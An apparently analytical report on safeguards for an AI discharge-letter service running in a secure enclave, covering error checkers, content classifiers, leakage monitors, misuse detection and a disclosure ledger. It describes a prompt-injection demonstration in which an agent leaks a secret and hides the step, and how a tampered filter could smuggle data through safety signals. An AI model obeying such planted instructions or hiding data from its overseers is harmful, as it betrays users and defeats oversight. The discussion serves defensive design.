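
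A program that checks the letter sentence by sentence will not detect omissions, such as a missing allergy, so a second pass should look in the letter for each current drug, allergy and diagnosis in the record. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports that ten physicians who used an AI tool to summarise patients' charts complained more often about missing or confusing information than about hallucinations. The tool also changed one patient's "moderate" aortic stenosis to "severe", an error that comparing only numbers would miss.

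The simplest checkers use no language model. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes one that splits the summary and the record into individual claims, then uses fixed rules to compare their numbers, negation and order of events. Such rules suit doses because they can reliably distinguish "5 mg" from "50 mg", provided the program has matched the right two claims.

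CuraView uses a language model for the comparison. For each patient, it builds a graph that links the patient to diagnoses, tests and drugs. For each sentence of the summary, it retrieves the 20 most relevant entries and their direct neighbours. A 14-billion-parameter model then grades the sentence from E1 (the record explicitly supports it) to E4 (the record contradicts it). A sentence that the record neither supports nor contradicts, such as one describing an invented operation, gets E3.

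Ye and colleagues tested CuraView on 1,103 sentences from 50 patients' summaries, after another program had inserted errors such as "aspirin 325 mg" in place of "aspirin 81 mg". CuraView's fine-tuned model found 90.9% of the contradictions, up from 43.0% before fine-tuning, and 76.5% of its alarms about contradictions were correct. A commercial cloud model found 74.5% and raised fewer false alarms. The fine-tuned model runs on a single consumer graphics card, so the company could run it inside the TEE instead of sending records to an outside service.

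These results may not carry over to real letters, because the same generator produced the errors in both the test and the training data. Ye and colleagues reply that the detector never sees the generator's notes, and that a manual review of a sample agreed with about 97% of the labels. The review supports the labels, but it doesn't show that a model's own mistakes resemble the inserted ones. Ye and colleagues also left out the discharge instructions, which tell patients what to do at home.

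Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, had 12 physicians grade the risk in 840 texts from six medical tasks, many with deliberate errors. Language models then had to separate the safe texts from the unsafe ones. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o caught 79.2% of the unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 9.4% of the safe ones. The much smaller Llama-3.2-3B caught 91.9% but also flagged 44.0% of the safe ones. Both models date from 2024, and a current one may well do better, so the company should repeat the test with the model it plans to use.

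### A day's letters

Suppose the service writes 100,000 letters a day and 1 in 1,000 contains a serious error. Suppose also that a checker catches 90% of the wrong letters and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones. (All four numbers are assumptions.) With N letters, an error rate p, a catch rate c and a false-flag rate f, the number of flagged letters is

N · [p·c + (1 − p)·f] = 100,000 · [0.001 · 0.9 + 0.999 · 0.02] = 2,088.

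Only 90 of the 2,088 are truly wrong, or about 1 in 23. The other 10 wrong letters go out without a flag.

At three minutes a letter, the reviews take about 104 hours, or one seven-hour day for 15 people. Reading all 100,000 letters in a day would take 714 people. But reviewers who see 22 correct letters for every wrong one will be tempted to skim. If they recognise only 80% of the errors in the letters they read, they correct 72 letters, and 28 wrong ones reach a family doctor.

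The company's staff are not allowed to read the letters the program flags, just as they are not allowed to read the hospitals' pooled training letters, so each flagged letter should go back to the doctor who asked for it and knows the patient. With 2,088 flagged letters a day across 200 hospitals, each hospital would get about ten a day, which seems manageable.

Most checkers give a score, and the company decides how high the score must be to trigger a review. The first three rows below show assumed settings for one checker. The last two apply the rates that Aali and colleagues measured to the same 100,000 letters.

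| Checker | Errors caught | Sound letters flagged | Letters to review | Errors missed | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold (assumed) | 70% | 0.5% | 570 | 30 | 4 |
| Medium threshold (assumed) | 90% | 2% | 2,088 | 10 | 15 |
| Low threshold (assumed) | 97% | 10% | 10,087 | 3 | 72 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 79.2% | 9.4% | 9,470 | 21 | 68 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B | 91.9% | 44.0% | 44,048 | 8 | 315 |

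Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches 20 more errors, each of which requires 76 extra reviews, or just under four hours of reading. Lowering it from medium to low catches seven more, but each requires about 1,140 extra reviews, or 57 hours. That much reading might still be worthwhile to catch a tenfold dose of a blood thinner. A sensible compromise is to use the low threshold only for letters that mention especially dangerous drugs.

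Neither measured checker comes close to the assumed 90% and 2%. Those rates are also for whole letters, whereas a checker like CuraView judges sentences. If it wrongly flagged 2% of sentences, it would flag a third of sound 20-sentence letters (1 − 0.98^20 = 33%). To keep wrongly flagged letters to 2%, it could wrongly flag only about one sentence in a thousand.

The error rate of 1 in 1,000 may also be too optimistic. Asgari and colleagues found serious hallucinations in about 0.65% of sentences (44% of 1.47%). If these errors were independent, about 12% of 20-sentence letters would contain at least one. The assumed checker would then flag about 12,700 letters a day, 86% of them correctly, and miss about 1,200 wrong ones. The share of correct flags depends on how common errors are, so the 76.5% in the CuraView test is a poor guide to a ward where errors are rarer.

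The company therefore needs to know its own error rate before it hires anyone. Doctors can closely read a random sample of all letters, flagged or not. If they find no serious error in 3,000 letters, the company can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The sample has to be that large because a rate of nearly 3% could still produce 100 letters without a serious error.

### Harmful content

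The usual control is a classifier, a small model that labels text as harmful or harmless. An input classifier can block a request before it reaches the main model. An output classifier catches a harmful reply to a request that looked harmless.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a family of open-weight classifiers. On an English benchmark, the version with 0.8 billion parameters missed 9.5% of the harmful texts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the harmless ones. After its developers corrected labels they considered wrong, these rates fell to 3.1% and 3.2%. They seem to have corrected only cases where the classifier and the label disagreed, which can only make the classifier look better, because a harmful text that was both labelled and classified as harmless is still not counted as a miss. The developers accept that nearly all the false flags were real mistakes by the classifier. A version with 4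 billion parameters missed about as many harmful texts (3.4% after correction) but flagged fewer harmless ones (2.6%).

Hardly anyone asks a discharge-letter service for something dangerous, so false flags are the bigger everyday problem. At 3.2%, the classifier would stop 3,200 harmless letters a day. The rate could be higher in a hospital, where ordinary text describes stabbings and overdoses. Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, ran into this when they used GPT-4 on notes from five London hospitals. The default content filter classed some prompts as violent and blocked them, and the team had to install a custom configuration. (Even with the filter out of the way, reviewers rated the clinical summary accurate in only seven of nine test cases.)

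The company should test any classifier on real notes inside the TEE and adjust the categories that merely describe what happened to a patient. It can also rely less on the classifier by limiting the assistant's input to a patient's record and a letter template, with no free-text requests, so that employees have little opportunity to ask for anything else.

A classifier that works well may start to fail when its inputs change, for example because a hospital has opened a burns unit or changed its record system. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests an alarm for such changes. Each test paired a stream of inputs that changed with one that did not. The alarm detected 91.5% of the changes and gave false alarms in 5.6% of the 800 unchanged streams. For Llama Guard, Meta's open-weight classifier, the figures were 95% and 3%. An alarm only means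 that the inputs look different, so someone still has to label a fresh sample to find out whether the classifier makes more mistakes on them.

All these filters judge one text at a time, so misuse that someone spreads over many sessions needs a different control.

### Private data and the wrong reader

Private data can get into a letter from the model's weights or from the prompt. The weights are a risk if the company fine-tuned its adapter on real patients' letters, because a model can memorise rare details and repeat them to a stranger. Differential privacy reduces this risk by limiting each patient's influence on the weights. During training, the program computes how each patient's letters would change the weights, caps the size of each change and adds random noise to their sum.

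How much is "much" depends on ε. Suppose an attacker starts out thinking it equally likely that a certain patient was or was not in the training data. With δ = 0, studying the adapter can raise the attacker's confidence to at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε),

which is 73% for ε = 1, 95% for ε = 3 and 99.97% for ε = 8. A supplier who promises differential privacy without stating ε has promised very little.

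The hospital should also ask whether the supplier's program caps the effect of each patient or only of each letter. If the cap is per letter, a patient with 12 letters in the training set is guaranteed only 12ε, which is weaker protection than ε. Stronger protection needs more noise, which tends to make the generated letters worse. The supplier can test for memorisation by adding letters about fictional patients to the training data, each with an invented telephone number, and trying to make the adapter complete the numbers. If the supplier can train only on letters about fictional patients, the adapter will have no real patients' details to memorise.

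To protect the patient whose record is in the prompt, the company instead needs an access rule based on who will receive the letter. The ward doctor who requests the letter is allowed to read the whole record, but the letter might go to a physiotherapist who has no right to see the psychiatric notes. The program that assembles the prompt should therefore include only documents that the recipient is allowed to read, and it should start each letter with an empty history.

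An instruction such as "do not mention psychiatric care" is weaker, because the model has the notes and may use them anyway. The access rule has a gap of its own. A drug list that includes lithium suggests bipolar disorder to any clinician, even if the model never saw the diagnosis. A doctor has to decide whether the recipient needs to know about the lithium. (Tool calls can leak data too, and need limits of their own.)

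### The Trusted Model Environment

An access rule can't help when a reader is allowed to know an answer but not to see the document behind it. For example, a health insurer might be entitled to know whether a hospital stay was medically necessary, but not to read the notes. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, the September 2026 paper mentioned earlier for its start-up hash of the weights, addresses this case. Its design, TME, puts a model in a TEE and adds controls on what the model's answers reveal.

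The first control is latent adversarial training. Before deployment, a training program shifts the model's internal values h by a small amount d, in whichever direction makes the model most likely to reveal a protected item s. It then adjusts an adapter θ so that the model withholds the item anyway:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖d‖ ≤ r of −log(1 − P_θ(s | x, q; h + d)) ] + β · KL(P_θ ‖ P_0).

Here x is the private document, q is the question and r is the largest permitted shift. The last term penalises drift from the model's original behaviour P_0, so that the model remains useful.

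The second control checks finished answers. A separate monitor model, Qwen3-8B, judges whether an answer reveals a protected item, even in paraphrase. If so, Qwen3-8B rewrites the answer without the item. If the monitor's verdict is unreadable, the system treats the answer as a leak. TME also generates a fixed number of tokens for every answer, so that generation time doesn't reveal the answer's length.

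The experiments cover three applications, each tested with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first, several parties ask questions about one party's private document. In the second, the parties learn which categories their private collections share, but not the items. In the third, they query a private database, and the model reads every record in a fixed order so that an observer cannot see which one mattered. The table gives the share of answers that repeated a protected item word for word under attack, as a range over the three models.

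| Application | TEE alone | With adversarial training | With monitor as well | Largest fall in task score (scale 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a document | 57–100% | 11–18% | 1% | 0.02 |
| Shared categories | 49–100% | 9–13% | 2–4% | 0.14 |
| Questions to a database | 79–100% | 3–23% | 0–3% | 0.03 |

A TEE alone does little about this risk. The hardware protected the computation, but the models still revealed the secrets in about half to all of their answers. The controls also interact. For one model in the database application, adversarial training raised leakage from 61% to 89% on questions that asked for indirect descriptions, and the monitor then reduced it to 5%. Testing only the finished system would not have shown the increase.

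A hospital can't assume that the low numbers in the fourth column would apply to it. The tests used Microsoft's Presidio to mark the protected items, and it looked for names, places, dates, email addresses and telephone numbers. It did not look for diagnoses, which a hospital most needs to protect. Disclosing an item that Presidio missed did not count as a leak, so the paper calls its leakage figures a lower bound. The tests also excluded the hard cases, where the correct answer overlapped with a protected item.

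The attacks were also fairly narrow. One of the two methods tried at most five prepared strategies. For paraphrased leaks, the judge that scored the results was Qwen3-8B, the same model as the monitor, so it may well miss the same paraphrases. On its own, the monitor caught between 75% and 98% of the leaks, depending on the application and model.

TME is also slow. On one NVIDIA H100, a model took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds to answer a question about a document. The monitor took another 8.6 seconds, and a rewrite took 29.4. Monitoring 100,000 letters one at a time would keep ten such GPUs busy all day, although processing several together takes less GPU time. Answering a single question by reading every record in a store of 3,000 guidelines would take roughly two hours, at about two to three seconds per record.

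The monitor is worth using for discharge letters, with a list of protected items that depends on the recipient. The service should return flagged letters to the doctor rather than rewrite them automatically, because a model that rewrites a letter to remove a name could also change a dose.

### Where to run the filters

All these filters read the patient's data in plain text, so they cannot run on an ordinary cloud service. The filtering must happen in the model itself, in a separate program in the TEE, or on the hospital's own computers.

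| Placement | Secrecy | Ease of update | Resistance to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained into the model | No extra reader | Slow; needs training and new tests | Anyone with the weights can fine-tune it away |
| Separate program in the TEE | Text stays inside the boundary | Moderate; needs a new build and an updated approved list | The operator cannot remove it unnoticed |
| Hospital's client | Text goes only where the hospital already reads it | Slow if staff must update thousands of computers | A local administrator or malware can switch it off |
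| Ordinary cloud service | The operator can read everything | Easy | The operator can switch it off |

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, similarly reports that fine-tuning removes controls inside a model, while controls on the platform around it can persist. It adds that these platform controls work only if whoever runs the service cooperates. In the hospital's case, the company could release a new build without the filter. The hospital would notice only if its client rejected unknown measurements and somebody read the code behind the new measurement.

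The TEE is the best place for most filters. They should run after the model has finished and before the virtual machine encrypts the reply. Nothing may change the text between the last check and the encryption. The company will want to change word lists and thresholds more often than code. It can keep them in a signed file, as long as the TEE hashes that file and reports the hash. Otherwise someone could set the threshold so high that the filter never flags anything, without changing the attestation.

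If the model drafts the letter for "Patient A" and the hospital's client inserts the real name afterwards, the client should check that the name, date of birth and record belong together, because no other part of the system can.

Attestation can confirm that the filter was in the TEE. TME also signs each verdict together with the answer it concerns, so a hospital can prove that the monitor examined a particular letter and passed it. But when a monitor misses a quarter of the leaks, the signatures on those wrong verdicts are still valid. The hospital should therefore ask for the filter's error rates on clinical text along with the attestation.

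### Disputed origin

Suppose a patient bleeds after taking 50 mg of warfarin, and the letter to the family doctor says "50 mg". The company says a doctor must have typed that dose, while the hospital blames the assistant. A third possibility is that someone forged the letter.

Signatures can settle this if the parties sign at the time. The TEE signs the draft together with hashes of the model, the instructions and the patient's record, as TME does. The doctor then edits and approves the draft, and the hospital signs the final letter with a key that never leaves its own machines. If the hospital keeps both versions, anyone it allows to see them can check whether the "50 mg" was already in the draft. The family doctor can verify the hospital's signature and reject a forgery. The TEE should add a random value to each text before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could guess a short standard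 letter and confirm the guess from its hash.

Content credentials apply the same idea to files in general. The C2PA standard, maintained by a group of technology and media companies, defines a signed record of who made a file and which tools they used. The record is attached to the file, so it is lost when a secretary copies the text into another program or prints it.

A watermark is part of the wording and survives copying. In one common scheme, a secret key divides the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" half, in a new way at each token, and the model slightly favours green tokens. A detector with the key counts the green tokens g among all T tokens and computes

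z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4).

An unmarked text of 200 tokens has about 100 green tokens. If the detector raises an alarm at 130, the z-score is 4.2, which about 1 in 90,000 unmarked texts would reach by chance. A service that tested 100,000 letters a day that doctors wrote themselves would wrongly flag about one of them.

This method works poorly for discharge letters. If the model can choose freely at every token and picks green 80% of the time, a text of 200 tokens has about 160 green ones, and z is 8.5. But after "warfarin 5", the next token has to be "mg", whatever its colour. If only 40 of the 200 tokens leave a real choice, the expected count falls to 112 and z to 1.7, which is too low to prove that the text is watermarked. Making the model favour green more strongly would help the detector, but a watermark should not influence a dose. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*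 (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for security reports, which also leave little freedom of wording. It also points out that watermarks concern where a text came from, not whether it is correct.

The same is true of signatures, but the hospital and the family doctor already know each other and can exchange public keys. Signatures therefore give them better evidence than a watermark could, so the company can leave the watermark out.

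## Detecting misuse when the operator cannot read the traffic

Filters in the TEE check one letter at a time, and some misuse looks harmless in any single letter. Suppose a ward clerk adds oxycodone, an opioid often sold illegally, to the records of patients who do not take it. The assistant writes their discharge letters, and accomplices use the letters to obtain the drug. Each letter matches its record, so the filters find nothing wrong. Detecting the fraud requires comparing many of the clerk's letters, but the company has promised the hospitals that its staff will not read or keep them.

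Large AI providers face the same conflict over cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation could come from an honest researcher. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) mentions a real operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

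### What a detector has to remember

Suppose that 2% of honest requests concern a patient whose record gained an opioid on the day of discharge, and that 20% of a thief's requests do. Suppose also that 1 account in 10,000 belongs to a thief. (All three numbers are assumptions.) After ten requests, k of which show this sign, the odds that the account belongs to a thief are

(1/9,999) · (0.20/0.02)^k · (0.80/0.98)^(10 − k).

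On its own, one suspicious request raises the probability of misuse only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000. If the detector keeps a record of ten requests and five are suspicious, the probability is about 78%. This calculation assumes that requests are independent, which is false on a surgical ward, where many patients leave with new painkillers. The detector should therefore compare the clerk with colleagues on the same ward.

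CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia as saying that a system cannot detect behaviour over time without retaining something. Here it could be enough for the TEE to keep two counts per account, which reveal very little. But counts cover only what somebody chose in advance to measure. With full transcripts, but not with counts, the company could search May's letters for a fraud it learned of in June, and an investigator could tell which patients the clerk used.

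If a service does keep transcripts, the hospital can ask the same questions that banks settled with Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial-sector security group spent months with Anthropic settling who holds the data, who holds the keys, what automated review can access, and when a human may look.

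### Thirty days of logs at the provider

In the simplest design, the provider keeps everything for a limited time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* introduced such a rule on 9 June 2026 for its most capable models, including Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic would keep prompts and replies for at least 30 days on every platform that offered these models, and longer if a safety investigation covered them or the law required it. The rule excluded zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider keeps neither prompts nor replies after answering.

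Anthropic justified the rule in a risk report, quoted by Axios, which called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". The company probably believed in the rule, since it adopted it despite expecting it to be unpopular and to endanger its business, especially if competitors did not follow. That does not show that the provider itself must hold the logs, and Anthropic announced a different arrangement less than three months after the rule took effect.

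Customers had good grounds to object. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that the rule overrode ZDR agreements customers had already negotiated, with no way to opt out. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that European buyers find retention by a provider awkward to approve under data protection law and the rules for health records. Customers could still choose another model, however, because Anthropic did not impose the requirement on the latest version of Opus, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

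The company in the hospital example runs an open-weight model, so it would be making such a rule for itself. At 100,000 letters a day, its store would hold three million letters at any time, and anyone who obtained the key could read them all. The TEE would still keep the cloud operator out, but the hospital would again have to trust the company. To reduce the exposure, the company could encrypt each hospital's logs under a separate key, which the key service would release only if a named person at the hospital and another at the company both agreed. Even then, if a clerk forged one letter every five weeks, reviewers could not compare the forgeries because the store would never hold two of them at once.

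### Logs at the customer, a signal at the provider

On 19 August 2026, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which leaves the transcripts with the customer. An automated system looks across related interactions for patterns such as repeated probing of safeguards, coordination across accounts, or an agent that keeps acting after being told to stop. When it finds one, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives a safety signal that gives the category and severity of the activity. OpenAI then decides whether to act against the account without seeing the content. OpenAI is also developing a version that stores the transcripts on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.

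OpenAI argues that data retention by providers conflicts with many customers' security obligations and with their promises to the people they serve. Axios reports that the system is for eligible business and API customers, not consumer ChatGPT plans.

Anthropic soon moved in the same direction. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that stores the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account, and Anthropic promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the system was ready. A public beta opened on 23 November 2026. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that customers must still keep prompts and replies for 30 days, but they control the storage and the encryption keys. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the stored data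 for 15 minutes at a time. If the software finds something, the customer gets an alert with details, and Anthropic gets an alert but no access to the data.

In August, Gogia summed up the disagreement by saying that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. By November, both companies offered roughly the arrangement Gogia had attributed to OpenAI.

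A customer's key keeps a thief from reading the stored files, but the scanner has to decrypt them. The hospital therefore needs to know where the decryption takes place and which program does it. The Next Web wrote in August that nobody outside OpenAI could check the company's central claim that its system traces patterns while no employee reads them. Gogia considers the architecture workable and verification the hard part. Help Net Security reports that on Amazon Bedrock and in deployments that Google manages, the cloud provider operates Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic says that staff of neither firm can review the content, but the hospital's risk register lists a cloud administrator as an adversary. For discharge letters, the scanner should therefore run in an attested TEE, and the key service should release the log key only to a program with that scanner's measurement.

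Zero data retention covers only what happens to data after the model replies. Metz reports that OpenAI is alpha testing "private inference", which would hide prompts from OpenAI even during processing.

Reports differ on whether customers can read their own evidence. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) says that Anthropic's documentation describes a protected format that the customer's staff cannot read directly and that may include the model's reasoning. Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* says that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Both could be right if the team looks up the conversation in its own application's logs. The alert, which Anthropic calls a Safety Case, lists the type of harm, the case's status and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but not their text. A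 hospital that kept no readable copy of the conversation might therefore receive an alert it could not investigate.

Exame also reports that the monitoring covers requests through the Messages API but does not automatically extend to uploaded files, batch results or sessions of Anthropic's managed agents. An attacker who knew this would try those routes first.

The arrangement is weakest against a dishonest customer. If a group of spies sets up a company and opens an account, the company holds all the evidence of its own misuse. The provider can close the account after a signal of misuse, but it can't read the transcripts to find out what the group was attacking or whom to warn. This matters less with hospitals, where the likely offender is one employee and the hospital wants to know about the misuse.

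### How much a signal can reveal

A safety signal says something about the text it came from, and the designer can put a limit on how much. If a signal has n possible values, it carries at most log₂ n bits. With eight values, "nothing found" included, that makes

log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

"Nothing found" has to count as an output value even if the TEE sends no message in that case, because the recipient also learns something when no message arrives.

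The total depends on how often the TEE may send one:

| Rule | Signals a day | Most they can reveal in a day |
|---|---|---|
| One signal per request, 100,000 requests | 100,000 | 300,000 bits |
| One signal per account per day, 500 accounts | 500 | 1,500 bits |

A filter that works as intended reveals far less than the first figure. If it reports nothing for 99.9% of requests and spreads the rest evenly over the other seven values, the average signal carries about 0.014 bits, or some 1,400 bits a day in total. The upper limit matters because it also holds when the filter is faulty or has been tampered with. Someone who tampered with it could use the eight values as a code and send a ten-digit insurance number, which takes 33.2 bits, in twelve signals. A busy ward produces that many signals within an hour or so under the first rule, while one account takes twelve days under the second.

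Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, discuss OpenAI's white paper on PSP, published on 22 September 2026. According to them, PSP limits each review to predefined signals of bounded size, but how much repeated reviews reveal in total remains an open issue. Under the two rules in the table, that total differs by a factor of 200, although each signal is equally small.

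The calculation holds only if nothing else about the signal varies. If the filter could choose which of the day's 1,440 minutes to send it in, that choice could reveal up to 10.5 more bits. If the signal also named one of an account's 200 letters, it could reveal up to 7.6 more. So a small program in the TEE should send messages of fixed length at a fixed time and discard anything else the filter produces. The hospital's auditor can check this program without understanding the filter. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the abstract of a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists software updates among the unsolved difficulties of such systems. Keeping the sending program separate helps here too, because the company can improve the filter every month without changing the limit on what the filter can reveal.

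A single bit can reveal whether a patient has HIV, so the number of bits does not measure how sensitive the information is. The eight categories should therefore describe what the account holder did, such as "unusual pattern of opioid letters", and never the patient's condition.

A daily signal delays the alarm by up to 24 hours. For urgent cases the TEE can refuse further requests from the account at once and report the reason that evening. (The refusals are visible from outside and reveal a little too, so the auditor should include them in the count.)

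### Statistics, sealed services and metadata

Another option is to release only statistics. In October 2025 Google described a system in which a language model in a TEE sorts users' data into categories, and the system releases only totals protected by differential privacy. The program adds random noise to each total. If each account can change a total by at most one, the noise can come from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. At ε = 1 the noise is typically one or two, so the company would easily see the number of accounts triggering the opioid alarm rise from 200 last month to 400 this month.

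Differentially private totals would not find the clerk. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, a released total can multiply the odds that any one account misbehaved by at most e, about 2.7, so a suspicion of 1 in 10,000 could rise only to about 2.7 in 10,000. This limit protects the thief as much as it protects honest users. Publishing new totals every day weakens it because the values of ε add up, and after 30 days at ε = 1 the guarantee is close to worthless. Shiina and colleagues raise a related objection to aggregate methods, which is that a suspected abuse or a rare failure may need context that totals do not contain. Statistics are still a good way to discover that a new kind of misuse is spreading and needs a detector.

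A sealed consumer service goes furthest towards secrecy. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes TEE-based infrastructure meant to let people use AI on their messages privately. Meta says its use must be optional and people must be able to keep their most sensitive chats out of AI features. Private individuals have no security department to hold logs and investigate alerts, so moderation in such a service has to happen inside the TEE, where a filter can block a request without reporting it to anyone.

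If the filter also forgets each refusal, an attacker can simply try again with different words. Suppose it misses 1% of rewordings, independently of each other. After 300 attempts the chance that at least one has got through is

1 − 0.99^300 = 95%.

A counter in the TEE that locks the account after 20 refusals would reduce this to 18%. But the counter has to link each refusal to an account, and if the service keeps users anonymous, an attacker could start again from zero. Even with encryption, the designer has to choose between keeping users anonymous and tracking their refusals.

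The company could also look only at metadata, meaning who sent a request, when, and how large it was. This works well against some stolen logins. If an account that normally requests 20 letters a day requests 600 between two and four in the morning, the company can suspect a problem without reading them. Metadata would not help against the clerk, whose hours and number of letters are normal. If letters are padded to a few fixed sizes to protect against eavesdroppers, the company also loses most of what it could have learned from size.

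### CORDE, a log of everything that leaves

All the designs so far limit what may leave the TEE. CORDE, published in November 2026 by Shiina and four colleagues, all at the company Acompany, instead makes the service keep a record of what does leave. Under its principle, "Confine or Declare", a user's data and anything derived from them, such as a summary, a search query or a fault diagnosis, stay in the TEE by default. Before sending any of these to the provider or a third party, the service must declare them by recording their exact contents, the recipient and the stated reason in a log that the user can read.

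Shiina and colleagues demonstrated CORDE with synthetic data. A user told an agent a secret reference number and asked it not to send the number to external services. Later the user asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to open a "verification" address with the secret in it and not to mention this step. The agent opened the address and replied with only the opening hours. The log had recorded the outgoing address before the request left, so the user could find the secret there. CORDE did not stop the leak, and Shiina and colleagues leave prevention to other defences, such as limits on tool calls.

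CORDE runs the inference service, which contains the agent and the model, in one TEE and the ledger service in another. Before the hospital's assistant mails a letter, the inference service sends the ledger service a declaration containing the letter, the address and the reason for sending it. The ledger service stores the declaration permanently and returns a confirmation. The assistant mails the letter only after it receives the confirmation.

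A programmer could forget this order, so Shiina and colleagues wrote a library for the programming language Rust that enforces it. The library wraps every value that comes from a user in a type that carries the user's identity. A function that sends data outside accepts only a declared value, checks that the recipient matches, and uses the value up, so that one declaration covers one transmission. Whatever an outside tool sends back becomes confined data again. A separate program checks that the code doesn't leak data by another route, such as a file or a global variable. It examined 41,622 statements in the compiler's intermediate form of the code in under eight minutes.

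The user also needs to know that the log is complete. The ledger numbers each user's declarations consecutively. The hospital's client sends a nonce when it requests the declarations, and the ledger signs the nonce together with the latest number, n. The client then checks that it has received every declaration from 1 to n, each with a valid signature, so the check fails if someone has deleted one.

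This still leaves what Shiina and colleagues call a split view. The provider could run two genuine ledgers, so that the assistant declares its disclosures to one while the hospital's client reads the other, which is empty. Both ledgers would run the right software and pass attestation, and neither would contain an altered record. To prevent this, each ledger creates its own key pair at start-up, and the public key serves as its identity. The inference service commits to one ledger's public key and reports it over the attested connection before the client sends any data. The client later accepts only records whose signatures trace back to that key. The ledger also holds the decryption key for stored conversations and releases it only to an approved inference service tied to that same ledger. Otherwise the provider could decrypt old conversations in an instance that reports to a different ledger.

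To measure the overhead, Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. They ran Qwen3-32B on Microsoft Azure, using an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode and AMD SEV-SNP. Three more confidential virtual machines held copies of the ledger.

| | Without declarations | With CORDE |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 153.66 s | 154.34 s (+0.44%) |
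| Tool calls per task | 18.54 | 18.54 |
| Tasks solved | 13.28% | 13.28% |
| Time per declaration | none | 43 ms |

The increase is small partly because the model was slow, with inference taking nearly all of the two and a half minutes. An agent that made the same calls in 20 seconds would take about 4% longer. The team ran each configuration only once, so the total of 0.8 seconds it timed directly for a task's declarations is a better guide than the 0.44%. The low success rate was the same in both configurations and reflects the model and its set-up.

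One ledger handled about 880 declarations a second. The hospital service would need about two a second to declare 100,000 letters and 100,000 safety signals a day. Shiina and colleagues also compared the log with what the tool servers had received, and all 13,402 requests matched. When they deliberately made declarations fail, the data stayed inside. They describe these results as evidence, not a formal security proof.

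### What CORDE assumes

CORDE depends on the TEE hardware and its manufacturers, and on someone having reviewed the code of both services. The login system must identify users correctly, and the provider must be unable to impersonate them. The inference server, vLLM, isn't written in Rust, so the library cannot check it, and users have to trust it to keep requests separate and send no data outside. CORDE does not cover timing or hardware side channels, or what recipients do with the data.

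Shiina and colleagues make a more unusual assumption, that the provider would take private data if nobody could notice but avoids anything that leaves a visible trace. They need this assumption because a provider could declare a block of ciphertext that only it can decrypt. The log would record the block accurately, but the user would see only meaningless characters. The assumption is reasonable for a company that sells privacy to hospitals, if somebody reads the log and asks about such a block. It is less reasonable for a provider that is about to go bankrupt or is acting under a secret court order.

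Users may also be unable to tell whether the ledger crashed or the provider destroyed it on purpose, because they see an error in both cases. If too many copies of the ledger fail at once, its keys are lost and users can no longer retrieve their records. The hospital's client should therefore download new declarations every day and keep its own copy.

Nobody will read 100,000 declarations a day, so the hospital needs a program that compares each one with what the hospital expected, for example by checking that every letter went to the practice on the patient's file. Because the log holds the full text of every letter, the hospital has to protect it as carefully as the patient records.

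Using CORDE for safety signals raises two more problems. If each doctor or clerk is a separate "user", the suspect can open the log and read the signal about himself. The library also does not combine data from different users, so a detector could not compare the clerk with his colleagues. Counting the whole hospital as one user and having its security officer read the log would solve both problems. Comparisons between hospitals would then have to rely on the signals each hospital's TEE has already released.

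### Appeals, investigations and legal duties

| Design | Misuse across sessions | Who can read the content | Appeals | Investigating an incident | Legal reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider keeps logs for 30 days | Detectable, also across customers | Provider's reviewers | Provider can check the text | Provider can investigate until deletion | Provider has the evidence |
| Customer keeps logs, provider gets a signal | Detectable where the scanner covers the traffic | Customer, if its copy is readable | Customer must supply the text | Mostly the customer's job | Needs a stated exception |
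| Private statistics | Trends only | Nobody at the provider | No individual decision to appeal | Too little detail | No usable evidence |
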